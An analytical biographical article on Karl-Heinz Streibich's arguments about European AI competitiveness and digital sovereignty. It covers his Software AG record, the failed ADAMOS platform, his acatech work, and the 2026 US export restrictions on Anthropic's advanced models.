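# Karl-Heinz Streibich on European AI competitiveness and digital sovereignty

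## Who Karl-Heinz Streibich is and what he has argued

Karl-Heinz Streibich (born 1952) is a German software executive and adviser on technology policy. He ran Software AG, based in Darmstadt, from 2003 to 2018. He then became one of the two presidents of acatech, the German Academy of Science and Engineering, and co-chair of Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform"), a government-backed network of AI experts.

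Streibich argues that Germany and Europe are falling behind the United States and China in digital technology. He wants them to respond with software and AI for industry, data that companies share, a single home market in which European firms can grow, and digital infrastructure under their own control. In a 2022 interview with bdvb aktuell, the magazine of a German economists' association, he said that networks, cloud services, applications and data spaces are the infrastructure of the digital world, as bridges and roads were for earlier generations. He said Germany was at least as far behind in this infrastructure as China had been in industrialisation ten years earlier. He meant the comparison as a warning, although China was already the world's largest manufacturer by then. He also asked how competitive Germany is in the digital world and how well its digital infrastructure would hold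 up in difficult times. The second question concerns what he and others call digital sovereignty, roughly the ability to decide for oneself how to use and shape digital technology.

### Career

Streibich studied communications engineering in Offenburg and began work in 1981 at Dow Chemical in Rheinmünster, according to The Wall Street Transcript's profile *Karl-Heinz Streibich* (2005). He moved to the American conglomerate ITT in 1984 and later ran the personal-computer business of its German subsidiary. In 1989 he joined the carmaker Daimler-Benz, which owned the IT services business debis Systemhaus. He joined the debis board in 1996 and managed its merger with T-Systems, the IT services arm of Deutsche Telekom, from 2000 to 2002. He became deputy chairman of T-Systems.

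Software AG (2003) named Streibich chief executive on 18 July 2003, and he started on 1 October. He became president of the academy acatech on 8 May 2018 and led both organisations until he left Software AG at the end of July. His term as president ended in March 2022, when acatech (2022) announced the election of Reinhard Ploss, the outgoing head of the chipmaker Infineon, as his successor.

In the meantime he had returned to Software AG. On 26 June 2020, shareholders elected him to the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the company's managers, with 56.01% of the votes. The other three candidates received between 66% and 77% (Software AG, *Ergebnisse der Abstimmungen TOP 2-6*, 2020). He went on to chair the board. Dürr, a maker of factory equipment, explained that he had given up the chair there to stand for election at Software AG, because holding both posts would have put him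 over the German governance code's recommended maximum of five supervisory mandates. He left the Software AG board on 31 January 2022, as the American investment firm Silver Lake invested €344 million in the company. In 2023 Silver Lake made a takeover offer of €2.2 billion, on which Clifford Chance (2023) advised Software AG.

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Chief executive, Software AG | October 2003 to July 2018 |
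| Supervisory board, Dürr (chairman from 2018) | 2011 to May 2020 |
| Supervisory board, Deutsche Telekom | from 2013 |
| President, acatech | May 2018 to March 2022 |
| Supervisory board, Siemens Healthineers | from 2018 |
| Supervisory board, Munich Re | from 2019 |
| Supervisory board, Software AG (later chairman) | June 2020 to January 2022 |

For nineteen months, Streibich was both a president of acatech, a publicly funded academy, and a member of a software company's supervisory board. During that time he co-wrote the 2021 acatech paper on digital sovereignty.

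### What Software AG sold

Six young engineers founded Software AG in 1969, and their first product was Adabas, a database for very large numbers of records. Streibich told The CEO Magazine in *Karl-Heinz Streibich* that he had taken over "more or less a one-product company". Adabas did not follow SQL, the database standard that most of the industry had adopted, and its revenue was shrinking. His remedy was to sell existing customers a related product.

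A large organisation typically runs its orders, stock and accounts on programs from different makers, and these programs cannot easily read one another's data. Software AG built and bought software that passes data between them. In 2007 it agreed to pay $546 million for webMethods, an American specialist in this field. It added tools for planning and automating business processes, then tools for analysing streams of data as they arrive. In 2017 it bought Cumulocity, whose software connects machines and sensors.

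Software AG's *Annual Report 2017*, the last one Streibich signed, lists sales of €879.0 million and 4,596 employees. The German business brought in €132.6 million, about 15% of sales, and the American business brought in €275.8 million, about 31%. Three years earlier, the company had described itself in *Stand Out in the Digital World* as Germany's second-largest software firm.

Other figures in the 2017 accounts make it harder to describe Streibich simply as an industrial software man. The newer connecting and analysing software made up 52% of sales and the old database line 25%, but the database line made slightly more profit before central costs, €156 million against €151 million. Manufacturers accounted for only 10% of product sales, compared with 59% for government, finance and IT services together. Software for connected machines, counted together with cloud services, brought in €15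 million, less than 2% of the total. Management expected the connected-machine business to grow by 70 to 100% in 2018. So the industrial software market Streibich argued for was more one his company hoped to win than one it already relied on for revenue.

### Industry 4.0, platforms, industrial AI and data spaces

Four terms recur in his argument. A factory that mills metal car parts on machines from several makers can illustrate all four.

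Industry 4.0 (*Industrie 4.0*) is the German name for connecting machines, products and factories through software and data. acatech, which developed the concept, describes it as real-time digital connectivity in industrial value creation. In the milling factory, sensors on each machine report the temperature and vibration of its spindle, the rotating shaft that holds the cutting tool. The production planners can see at once which machine is running slowly and move work to another.

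A medium-sized machine builder working alone can hardly afford to write the software that receives all these readings. That is the case for a digital platform, a software service on which many users and companies meet, trade or build, and which tends to gain value as it grows. In 2017 Software AG founded ADAMOS, a joint venture to run such a platform, with Dürr, the machine-tool builder DMG Mori, the optics company Zeiss and ASM PT, which supplies equipment for electronics factories. The machine builders all used the same core software, but each could put its own brand on the screens, and an application written for one could serve the others. Dürr listed early detection of maintenance needs and automatic ordering of spare parts among the uses. The partners also said that customers would have sovereignty over their data and that machine builders would not depend on external software providers.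 Software AG was itself a software provider, but it no longer counted as external because it was a shareholder in the venture.

Industrial AI is built for particular industries and trained on data from their work, unlike general-purpose or consumer AI. For example, factory engineers could train a model on the vibration readings that preceded past spindle failures, so that it warns them days before the next one. Text from the public internet contains few such readings, so advocates of industrial AI think the machines' owners have an advantage. Fraunhofer, Germany's large applied-research organisation, also argues that Germany could stand out globally in industrial AI if it builds a strong ecosystem for data and AI. It concedes that big international companies currently dominate language models, computing infrastructure and data platforms.

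One factory, however, may not have enough broken spindles to train a good model. Twenty factories together might, but they compete with each other, and machine readings can reveal what a company makes and in what quantity. A data space is meant to solve this through common rules and technical standards that let organisations share data while keeping control over its use. Each factory could allow its vibration readings to be used only for training a maintenance model. Streibich worked on the Mobility Data Space, a German venture for sharing transport data. According to acatech, he brought its public and private partners together and then became chairman of its supervisory board. He called it a blueprint for other data spaces and said each would need its own coalition of participants.

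### What acatech and Plattform Lernende Systeme do

Acatech's *Jahresbericht 2018* records that the German federal government and the states have funded the academy since 2008. Its members are scientists and engineers, and its senate consists of leading figures from technology companies and the big research organisations. Two presidents and a managing director run it. Acatech mainly gives advice. For example, it organised the Innovation Dialogues, in which the chancellor and several ministers met researchers and business people twice a year. It also coordinates the German hub of Gaia-X, a European initiative to set common rules for trustworthy cloud and data services. An acatech president therefore has regular access to policymakers but no power to make policy.

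Those people already largely accepted that Germany had a problem. *Angela Merkel pledges to continue the Innovation Dialogues* (2018), acatech's account of the ceremony at which Streibich took office, quotes Chancellor Merkel as saying that Germany had once been among the leaders in AI but was now discovering that it had fallen behind in using it widely.

Plattform Lernende Systeme is a narrower body, which the federal research ministry founded in 2017 at the suggestion of acatech and a government advisory forum. Its project office is at acatech. About 200 experts from research, business and civil society write papers and recommendations in seven working groups. Claudia Eckert, a later acatech president and co-chair, noted in the platform's 2024/2025 progress report that they do this work unpaid.

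After leaving Software AG, Streibich took over as co-chair from his fellow acatech president Dieter Spath. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Change to joint leadership* describes him as the business expert beside the research minister, Anja Karliczek. According to acatech's *Lernende Systeme*, the two led the steering committee, which sets the strategic direction and decides what the experts should work on. This gave Streibich real influence over the agenda, but the ministry appointed the committee's members, and the government was free to ignore their recommendations.

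In a November 2020 paper, the platform's steering committee asked for open European data spaces, independent and distributed cloud infrastructure, and AI systems that can be certified without overregulation. This is close to Streibich's own programme, but a committee wrote the text, so the platform's views should be attributed to him only with care. The statements attributed to him in the press release, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Zukunftsfähig mit KI* (2020), are mostly about public trust. He argues that people must be able to judge the opportunities and risks of AI, so that they can accept it or make an informed decision to reject it.

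### His interests and his record

Several of Streibich's proposals could benefit companies that he led or helped to oversee. Support for industrial software and AI would help Software AG and Dürr. Data sharing between companies requires software that connects separate systems, which was Software AG's largest line of business. Deutsche Telekom sells networks and cloud services, so it stands to gain if Europe relies on European providers. A more unified European market would probably also suit a company of its size. Siemens Healthineers makes medical equipment, and acatech called for much wider use of health data while Streibich was its president. The connection is weakest for Munich Re, a reinsurer.

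In 2017 Software AG also signed partnerships for connected machines with Deutsche Telekom, whose supervisory board Streibich sat on at the time, and with Siemens, the parent of Siemens Healthineers. His public argument could closely resemble his company's pitch to investors. In its 2017 report, Software AG told shareholders that Germany would need software know-how to keep its leading position in engineering and exports.

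Streibich's interests don't settle whether he is right. Germany may be behind in software even if a German software company would profit from saying so. His interests were also mixed. A closed European market would have hurt Software AG, which earned about twice as much in the United States as in Germany and in 2017 was developing a product with the Chinese company Huawei. Merkel, who had no software to sell, made a similar diagnosis. Fraunhofer also shares much of his view of industrial AI, although as a research organisation it has its own reasons to want investment in research. Streibich's interests are a reason to look for outside evidence, especially where he relies on the experience of companies he worked with.

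Streibich's book, *The Digital Enterprise* (2014), was published by Software AG and illustrates the digital transition with more than 20 customer examples. The other sources for his views are articles, short interviews and the acatech paper he co-wrote in 2021. Very little of this material is about AI alone, and he usually discusses AI as part of a larger argument about software, data and infrastructure. His term at acatech ended eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2020, the uses of AI that his steering committee had in mind were monitoring machines remotely, preventing production stoppages, planning complex deliveries and tracing infections.

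## The Software AG years: industrial software as Germany's answer to Silicon Valley

### From the digital company to industrial Germany

Streibich's 2014 book *The Digital Enterprise* was about companies in general more than industry. It argued that digital technology was becoming the decisive competitive factor in every business. Mobile devices, very large data sets and machines that exchange data were arriving together, and a company that ignored them would struggle to make its products stand out. Of the 22 contributors listed in the launch announcement from Software AG (2014), only about six came from manufacturers, including Daimler, Nissan, Siemens and General Electric. The others included banks, insurers and the Städel art museum in Frankfurt. Marc Benioff, head of the American cloud company Salesforce, wrote the foreword.

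A few chapters were closer to his later argument. William Ruh of General Electric wrote about 50 billion connected machines. Wolfgang Wahlster, who ran Germany's main AI research centre, described digital memories that would stay with a product from the factory to the recycling plant. The book is weak evidence for its own thesis, though, because a software company published it and most contributors described their own organisations' projects.

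In March 2015, at the CeBIT computer fair in Hanover, Streibich said that the era of one-size-fits-all software was over (Böhme, *CeBIT 2015*, 2015). He also said that Germany had "an excellent starting position" because it was an industrial nation. Software AG was using the fair to introduce a platform for custom-built data analysis, so his first remark also promoted the company's product.

Others at the fair were more cautious. Tim Höttges, the chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, thought it was too early to say whether Germany was ahead or behind. Klaus von Rottkay of Microsoft Germany put the country in the upper middle league and wanted people to do more and talk less. Streibich sounded much gloomier by 2022, when he compared Germany's digital infrastructure with China's earlier lag in industrialisation. His two statements don't strictly conflict, since the first was about factories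 and the second about networks and cloud services.

### The argument in The European Business Review

In an article for The European Business Review, probably from late 2016 or 2017, Streibich turned his optimism about German industry into a strategy for Europe. The article uses figures that the McKinsey Global Institute published in June 2016. Its examples include Bosch and Octo Telematics, which collects driving data for insurers. Software AG counted both among the partners it gained in 2016.

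He starts from the claim that software will become the main source of profit in manufactured goods. Suppose two milling machines cut metal equally well, but one also warns its owner before a part breaks. Buyers will pay more for that one. The steel costs about the same in both machines, and each extra copy of the warning software costs almost nothing, so most of the price difference is profit.

To argue that software is where the profit lies, Streibich uses the example of the car, putting software and electronics at 50 to 60% of its value. This figure gives his claim only limited support, because electronics includes physical parts such as chips, sensors, screens and wiring, many of which carmakers buy from suppliers. A part can also account for much of a car's value and still earn its maker very little. He would need figures for the profit on software alone.

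Streibich next argues that whoever owns the software takes the profit. Chancellor Merkel had already given this warning to business people in Mainz, in *Rede von Bundeskanzlerin Dr. Angela Merkel beim Jahresempfang der Wirtschaft Rheinhessens* (Merkel, 2016). She said digital companies could push in between manufacturers and their customers and reduce the manufacturers to an "extended workbench". A car buyer might then ask for a good self-driving algorithm and merely be pleased that somebody had also fitted the wheels and the engine.

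The danger is greatest where one software company can supply many manufacturers and where buyers care more about the software than the hardware. Smartphones fit this description well and self-driving cars might, but machine tools fit it less well. A factory buys a milling machine largely for its precision and for the engineers who repair it, and an outside software company would find it hard to control the machine without the builder's help. "Whoever owns the software takes the profit" is therefore a reasonable warning for carmakers, but it is too general for all of manufacturing.

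Merkel expected the next five to ten years to be decisive. Near the end of that period, the digital industry association Bitkom (2025) wrote that Germany still had to move from its traditional strengths to connected and autonomous vehicles. It reported that 78% of Germans thought the car industry could compete only through digital innovation, which shows how widely the public now accepts Streibich's diagnosis.

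He concludes from these premises that Europe should build on its factories and engineers instead of copying Silicon Valley. This makes some sense, because Europe has little chance of building a second Google but already has companies that know how paint shops and packaging lines work, and why they stop. But owning the factories does not guarantee owning the software, because an American company can partner with a German machine builder as easily as Software AG can.

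The final step is that manufacturers and software companies must develop products together, since neither has all the necessary knowledge. Streibich's business interest was most direct in this step. In its 2016 report, Software AG told shareholders that manufacturers were increasingly looking for software partners, and for Software AG in particular. Manufacturers could also hire programmers and write the software themselves. The machine-tool builder DMG Mori had done so with its control software, CELOS, which ran on 10,000 of its machines by 2017.

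### What McKinsey's "digital potential" measures

To support his warning, Streibich said that Germany was using 10% of its digital potential, Europe 12% and the United States 18%. These figures match those of the McKinsey Global Institute, but the term "digital potential" needs explanation.

McKinsey scored each sector on how much digital equipment its companies had, how much they used it, and the extent to which their workers had digital tools. The most digitised sector, information and communications technology, served as the frontier, with media and finance close behind. The percentage compares the whole economy with that frontier. A score of 10% therefore means that the average German company was far less digitised than a typical technology company, not that Germany was producing a tenth of what it could.

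Every country does badly on this measure, including the United States. Large traditional sectors scored low across Europe, so an economy with as much manufacturing as Germany's will tend to have a low total. McKinsey attributed only a third of the variation in Europe to differences between countries. Germany's low score also came when unemployment was at its lowest for 25 years, as Merkel told her audience in Mainz. She fairly called this a snapshot, but it shows that a low score was compatible with a strong economy.

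The British figure poses the biggest problem for Streibich's use of the data. The United Kingdom scored 17%, almost level with the United States, although it had no counterpart to Google or Amazon. McKinsey was measuring how much companies used digital technology, while Streibich was worried about who owned it. If every German company had moved its work to American cloud services, Germany's score would have risen and so would its dependence on the United States. The figures support his claim that German companies were slow to adopt digital technology, but they do not show who would take the profits.

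### ADAMOS

Streibich tried out his strategy in September 2017, when Software AG and four manufacturers announced ADAMOS, the platform for connected machines. The five founders held equal stakes. In DMG MORI's launch announcement, *World market leaders combine strengths in ADAMOS* (2017), they said they wanted it to become a global standard for machine building. Christian Thönes, DMG MORI's chief executive, argued that machine builders had to set their own digital standards. Streibich offered the manufacturers technology in which Software AG had invested more than €1 billion, and a partner that did not compete with any of them. He was also on the supervisory board of Dürr, one of the four.

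Besides the core software, the partners shared an "App Factory", which wrote applications for planning production, displaying the state of machines and predicting when they would need maintenance. But each company kept its own customers and marketed ADAMOS independently.

This made it easier for competitors to join but probably also weakened the platform. A factory that bought ADAMOS under a machine builder's own brand might not have known it was on a shared platform, so its use of the platform would have done little to attract others.

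The venture grew at first. Engel Austria, which makes machines for moulding plastic, and Karl Mayer, which makes textile machinery, joined as shareholders in March 2018, according to Dürr's *Two further shareholders* (2018). At the 2019 Hannover industrial fair, ADAMOS named ten companies as users. Some machine builders evidently needed more than access to shared software. ADAMOS later added training and consulting, which Dürr described as an easier way into the platform business for those interested.

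On 30 May 2023 the shareholders voted to close ADAMOS at the end of August. The company's closing accounts, ADAMOS's *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2023 bis zum 31.08.2023* (2025), show how little was left:

| ADAMOS, to 31 August 2023 | |
|---|---|
| Capital paid in by shareholders | €35.9 million |
| Total losses since founding | €35.7 million |
| Loss in 2022 | €8.3 million |
| Loss in the last eight months | €2.0 million |
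| Average number of employees in 2023 | 11 |

The founders had promised about 200 experts at launch, although that number covered the App Factory too and probably included the partners' own staff.

The accounts give no reason for the closure, but the budget may have contributed. The shareholders together put in about €6 million a year, which is very little for an attempt at a global standard, even though Dürr and DMG Mori each had annual sales of more than €3.5 billion. The partners also had other commitments. DMG Mori had CELOS, and Software AG was helping Siemens expand MindSphere, a rival platform for connected machines. Streibich publicly welcomed that partnership too. In 2023 Software AG was the target of Silver Lake's takeover, which probably made it harder to support a loss-making venture for the long term.

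At a German trade fair in April, a few weeks before the vote, Bernd Gross of Software AG described open platforms as a success. He told RCR Wireless (2023) that industrial companies had once been closed and had treated value creation as their private responsibility, but were now learning to work with others. He may have been right about their attitude, but machine builders could accept the idea of open platforms and still decide that Software AG's was not worth paying for.

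ADAMOS failed, and so did a similar American effort. General Electric, one of whose executives had written about 50 billion machines in Streibich's book, set up its own industrial software business in 2015, with a platform called Predix. It stopped being a separate subsidiary in 2024, when General Electric split up. There was still some demand for the underlying technology. Cumulocity, Software AG's connected-machine business, became independent again through a management buyout in January 2025 and now has about 270 employees.

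On balance, ADAMOS counts more against Streibich's remedy than against his diagnosis. Machine builders still need software, but an alliance whose members share the costs while keeping all their own customers does not seem a good way to build a platform.

### Was one-size-fits-all software finished?

Streibich's CeBIT prediction was wrong about basic software infrastructure but largely right about the software companies run on it. American cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft rent the same computing power, storage and databases to banks, factories and governments. Few companies would want a custom-built database, just as few would want a custom-built electricity supply. Customers then adapt these shared services to their own needs.

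His own company's products followed the same pattern. Adabas was a standard database, and Software AG told The CEO Magazine that it would support the product beyond 2050. ADAMOS was also standard software at its core. Böhme reported that an executive of SAP, Germany's largest software company, warned at CeBIT that technology would not succeed once its complexity became unmanageable. Custom software is particularly prone to this problem, because somebody has to maintain every version.

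This matters for Streibich's larger argument because, if the profit is in software and only the standard layer can serve every industry, much of that profit may go to companies with no expertise in manufacturing. European firms could do well in specialised applications and still pay an American company every time someone uses those applications.

### Industrial AI and general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models have made the case for specialisation less certain, because a single model can draft a contract, write a program and explain a machine's error message. In 2025 and 2026, Plattform Lernende Systeme and Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, still argued for specialised industrial AI. Their proposal is an updated version of Streibich's strategy, in which Europe competes where it has factories, expertise and data.

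The EU's special envoy for industrial AI took a similar line in a blueprint at the end of November 2026. *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the envoy wants Europe to concentrate on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics. The blueprint also proposes raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. That target goes beyond Streibich's original argument, which relied on strengths Europe already had. Europe would have to build the computing capacity at great expense, in competition with American companies.

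Investors have begun to wonder whether specialised industrial software will keep its value. The Edge Singapore reported fears that companies would use AI to write their own programs instead of buying them from suppliers such as Siemens. One product at risk is Teamcenter, which carmakers use to manage the design and manufacture of battery packs. The Siemens division concerned brought in about 22% of the group's revenue in the 2025 financial year.

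Andre Kukhnin, an analyst at the bank UBS, thought the fears were overdone for customers in aerospace, cars and electronics. A company that saves tens of thousands of dollars on software licences gains nothing if it then has to build more prototypes. This is a good argument for software that simulates an aircraft part, where a mistake is costly and hard to spot. It is much weaker for a screen that shows which machines are running or a tool that helps plan production. Those were among the first applications ADAMOS planned to offer, and a factory's own engineers can now write such software with the help of a general-purpose model.

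Machine data remains the strongest asset of industrial AI, but its owner doesn't have to train a separate European model to benefit from it. A machine builder can give its machine readings and repair records to an American general-purpose model and ask it to find the pattern, or to write a smaller program that does. The company would keep its data advantage and might well sell better machines, but it would also pay an American supplier for the part of the work that Streibich argues is the most profitable.

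## At acatech: AI, company size and dependence on the United States

As chief executive of Software AG, Streibich had worried mainly about who would earn the profits from industrial software. At acatech he was also concerned that European companies were too small to compete and that Europe relied on American services which the US government could take away. He explained both concerns to Willi Rugen, president of the economists' association bdvb, in a conversation published in *bdvb aktuell* as *Wir brauchen die Aufklärung 2.0* ("We need Enlightenment 2.0").

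The interview dates from late 2020, although a copy went online in 2022. It appeared in *Corona-Schocks*, issue 150 of the magazine bdvb aktuell, which covers October to December 2020. The content fits that date, since Streibich complains about people arguing over whether Covid aid should come to 500 or 750 billion, and EU leaders had agreed on a €750 billion package that July. He therefore compared German digital infrastructure with China's earlier lag in industrialisation during the first year of the pandemic.

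### The case for European champions

Streibich began with payroll at Software AG, which had 24 different payroll systems in 26 European countries when he ran it. Almost every country has its own rules for the tax and social contributions that these systems calculate. Software AG had about 4,600 employees worldwide in 2017, so even if all of them had worked in Europe, each system would have served fewer than 200 people on average.

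Streibich wanted a uniform European economic area that companies could enter easily. He said firms valued at 40 to 80 billion could then grow to between 300 and 600 billion, as Google and Facebook had done because of their home market. He argued that Germany should do whatever was necessary to create this area, even if that meant paying the EU another 100 billion a year, and that Germany would benefit most.

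Streibich did not explain why a bigger market should produce bigger companies. The usual explanation is that software is expensive to write and almost free to copy, so a company with more customers has more money left over to improve its product. An American company can reach over 300 million people with one language and largely one set of rules. The EU has more people, but to reach them a company has to adapt its product and contracts to different languages and rules.

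The payroll example supports only a small part of this. Running 24 payroll systems is a nuisance, but it can't explain why a company is worth a few billion instead of several hundred billion. National governments also set taxes and social contributions, and they would have to give up some of that power before one system could serve everyone. Streibich did not say how 100 billion a year would persuade them. The sum would have raised the EU's budget, then about €170 billion, by more than half. His proposal is also open to a criticism he made earlier in the same interview, that organisations point to what they have paid instead of what they have achieved.

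Some companies have also become very large without a big, uniform home market. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for printing the most advanced chips, and the German software company SAP have each been worth more than €300 billion. The chip manufacturer TSMC grew even larger in Taiwan, which has about 23 million people. All three sell to businesses around the world. SAP may even have gained from Europe's divisions, since companies buy its software partly because it handles many countries' accounting and payroll rules.

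A home market matters more to a service like Facebook, which people join because their friends are already there. Streibich's argument is therefore stronger for consumer platforms, where he had advised Europe not to copy Silicon Valley, than for the industrial software he recommended instead.

Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, made a broader version of the case in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. He observed that nobody in the EU had built a company worth more than €100 billion from scratch in the previous fifty years. Draghi also blamed the divided market, along with too little risk capital, a shortage of skills, burdensome regulation, and electricity prices two to three times those in the United States. Expensive electricity matters much more to a company that trains large AI models than to one that writes payroll software.

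It is hard to separate these causes. Draghi reported that close to 30% of the European start-ups that had reached a value of $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the United States. A founder who moves there gets closer to both American customers and American investors. Europe also has not tried the proposed remedy. A year after Draghi's report, the European Policy Innovation Council, a think tank in Brussels, found that the EU had fully carried out only about 11% of his recommendations. A single market would probably help European companies grow, but Streibich gave no calculation to show that it would raise their value more than sevenfold.

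### The sale of Software AG

Software AG never came near the size Streibich had in mind. When Silver Lake agreed to invest in December 2021, the shares stood at €38.78. Streibich, the departing chairman, called the American firm "a great new partner", and Software AG expected a Silver Lake director to succeed him. Silver Lake took over the company in 2023 at €32 a share, which valued it at €2.6 billion, according to RCR Wireless' *Software AG completes €2.6bn sale to US private equity firm Silver Lake*.

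The other interested party was also American. Rocket Software, a competitor controlled by the investment firm Bain Capital, approached Software AG in May 2023. The company turned it down and told shareholders that Silver Lake's offer would speed up its strategy as an independent company with headquarters in Germany (Software AG, 2023).

That independence was short-lived. In December 2023 IBM (2023) agreed to pay €2.13 billion for two of Software AG's businesses, webMethods and StreamSets. This was about four-fifths of the whole company's value in Silver Lake's deal. Silver Lake then sold the industrial data analysis business TrendMiner, the planning software Alfabet and the connected-machine business Cumulocity. Computer Weekly's *Software AG shrinks with sale of Alfabet and Cumulocity* describes what was left as two separately managed businesses. One sells the old Adabas database and its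 programming language, and the other software for modelling business processes. In September 2025 IT Reseller's *Software AG* reported that the remaining company probably faced large job cuts.

Streibich had bought webMethods in 2007 to make Software AG less dependent on Adabas, so the break-up undid much of his work. He had left the board more than a year before the takeover and was not responsible for what Silver Lake did next, though he had publicly welcomed the firm as an investor.

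The sale fits Draghi's concern about capital better than Streibich's about market size. Software AG already earned twice as much in the United States as in Germany, and a uniform European market would not have made its old database more popular. But no European buyer seems to have competed seriously for the whole company. The sale left European customers of webMethods dependent on an American supplier.

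### Could Washington switch off Microsoft or Google?

Streibich asked who could guarantee that the United States would not one day threaten to switch off Microsoft or Google unless Germany switched off Nord Stream 2, the Russian gas pipeline that Washington opposed. He said Europe had no counterweight. Rugen had just told him about finished ASML machines, each worth over 100 million, that were still in the Netherlands because the Americans would not let them go to China. Streibich saw this as all the more reason to make Europe's digital infrastructure independent. The example also complicates his remark about a counterweight, because Europe made something the whole world needed, but Washington had a say in who could buy it.

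American sanctions have since cut individual Europeans off from digital services. The United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. *German public sector keen to end reliance on US tech* (Deuse, 2026) reports that Guillou lost his accounts with Amazon and PayPal and could no longer book European hotels through Booking.com, which has an American parent company. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the court's chief prosecutor had also lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court. The motive in these cases was political, as Streibich had feared, but the sanctions targeted a handful of people.

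The restrictions on the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 affected far more people. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreigner could use its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives the sequence:

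| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | Anthropic offers the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order |
| 26 June | Washington allows selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available worldwide again |

The EU's cybersecurity agency was among those that lost access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) notes that the EU had to negotiate with the White House rather than the company that made the models. Streibich had imagined much the same relationship in 2020.

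But Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) gives a different reason. An administration official said the department acted after another company claimed it could get round the safety limits on Mythos, which could find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. Washington was not demanding anything from Europe. American users also lost the models, at least at first, which would make little sense if the aim were to put pressure on Berlin.

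The legal side of the case is more worrying for Europe. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the internet did not count as an export, but the order treated it as one. The order also relied partly on rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied them to foreigners everywhere. A customer with employees in Canada went to court to have the order overturned. If the department's reading of the law stands, it could extend to many other cloud services, including those sold by Microsoft and Google.

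The US government has shown it is willing to cut allies off from an American digital service with a letter to one company. It has not yet done so to force a European government to change its policy, and switching off Microsoft across Germany would be a much bigger step. It would also be expensive for the United States. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution argued in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that the June order worked against Washington's plan to sell American AI abroad. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reported that politicians as far apart politically as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined the calls for European AI. Fritzi Köhler-Geib, a board member of Germany's central bank, cited the order in the Bundesbank's *Interview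 with Fritzi Köhler-Geib* as a reason for Europe to develop its own alternatives.

But European governments continued to work with the United States. In the same month, the EU signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for AI, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

A partial cut-off may be more likely than a complete one. Lutz Niemeyer of ZenDiS, a state-owned company that helps German authorities replace American software, told Deuse that Washington could order companies to withhold security updates. He predicted that the German state would very quickly become unable to function. ZenDiS has an interest in this warning because it sells an alternative office package, openDesk. It has sold 160,000 licences, while the German public sector employs more than five million people. Not all private companies are moving away from American technology either.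 The electricity producer RWE recently agreed to use Amazon's AI products and store data in its cloud.

Two other remarks in the 2020 interview suggest a more modest answer than full independence. Streibich said people should count the total cost of a system, and that the price of nuclear power had left out accidents and waste. The same reasoning applies to a cheap cloud contract whose price leaves out the cost of losing the service. Rugen expected companies to respond to the pandemic by using two or three suppliers for the same technology, even at some loss of efficiency. A German ministry could do this with its office software long before Europe has a company comparable to Microsoft.

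### Is the United States losing its lead to China?

Streibich also predicted a world with two great powers, in which the United States would lose its technological lead while China kept rising. He said China had been the world's largest economy until the early nineteenth century and was becoming so again, almost as if the Roman Empire had come back to life. The comparison is of limited use for predicting technological leadership, because China had the largest economy in 1800 while Britain was building steam engines and mechanised cotton mills.

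He gave no date, so his forecast could still come true, but in AI, at least, it had not by December 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the best Chinese models as unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon, although they reportedly do most of what Fable 5 can.

The United States also leads in computing capacity. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

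The US government has tried to protect this lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The think tank CEPA describes a growing recognition that these controls have achieved less than intended, because China has found other ways to get computing power and train capable models.

Rugen was more cautious than Streibich in 2020. He answered the forecast by citing the machines ASML had not delivered as evidence that technological gaps remained. Chips are still China's main weakness six years later, so Rugen's objection has proved more accurate than the forecast.

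The Chinese models do affect Streibich's other fear, because their developers publish many of them for anyone to download. A European company can run one on its own computers, and no foreign government can switch off that copy. The company would still depend on a Chinese developer for the next version and probably on Nvidia for the chips.

### AI ethics and what Streibich leaves out

Streibich's statements on AI itself from these years are short: a few answers in the bdvb interview, a one-page foreword to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Designing Artificial Intelligence for the benefit of society* (2020), and a two-page interview in an academic journal, Buxmann's *Interview with Karl-Heinz Streibich on "Artificial Intelligence"* (2021).

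In the bdvb interview he compares the present with the Enlightenment of Immanuel Kant's time. People then had to rearrange their relations with one another as feudal rule gave way to more independence and a greater division of labour. Now, he says, they have to rearrange their relationship with technology, which is changing from a helper into an integral part of life. He worries that people will decline as machines do more for them. He says they already run more slowly and are weaker than they used to be, and that specialisation has narrowed what their minds can do.

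He also says that technology will soon understand and decide considerably more than humans, which is why he thinks the ethical debate about AI is so important. But he warns Europeans against only talking while others develop the technology.

This was a bold prediction for 2020. The progress report with his foreword described every AI system then available as "weak AI", able to solve problems only in limited contexts. General-purpose models now fit Streibich's expectation much better than that description.

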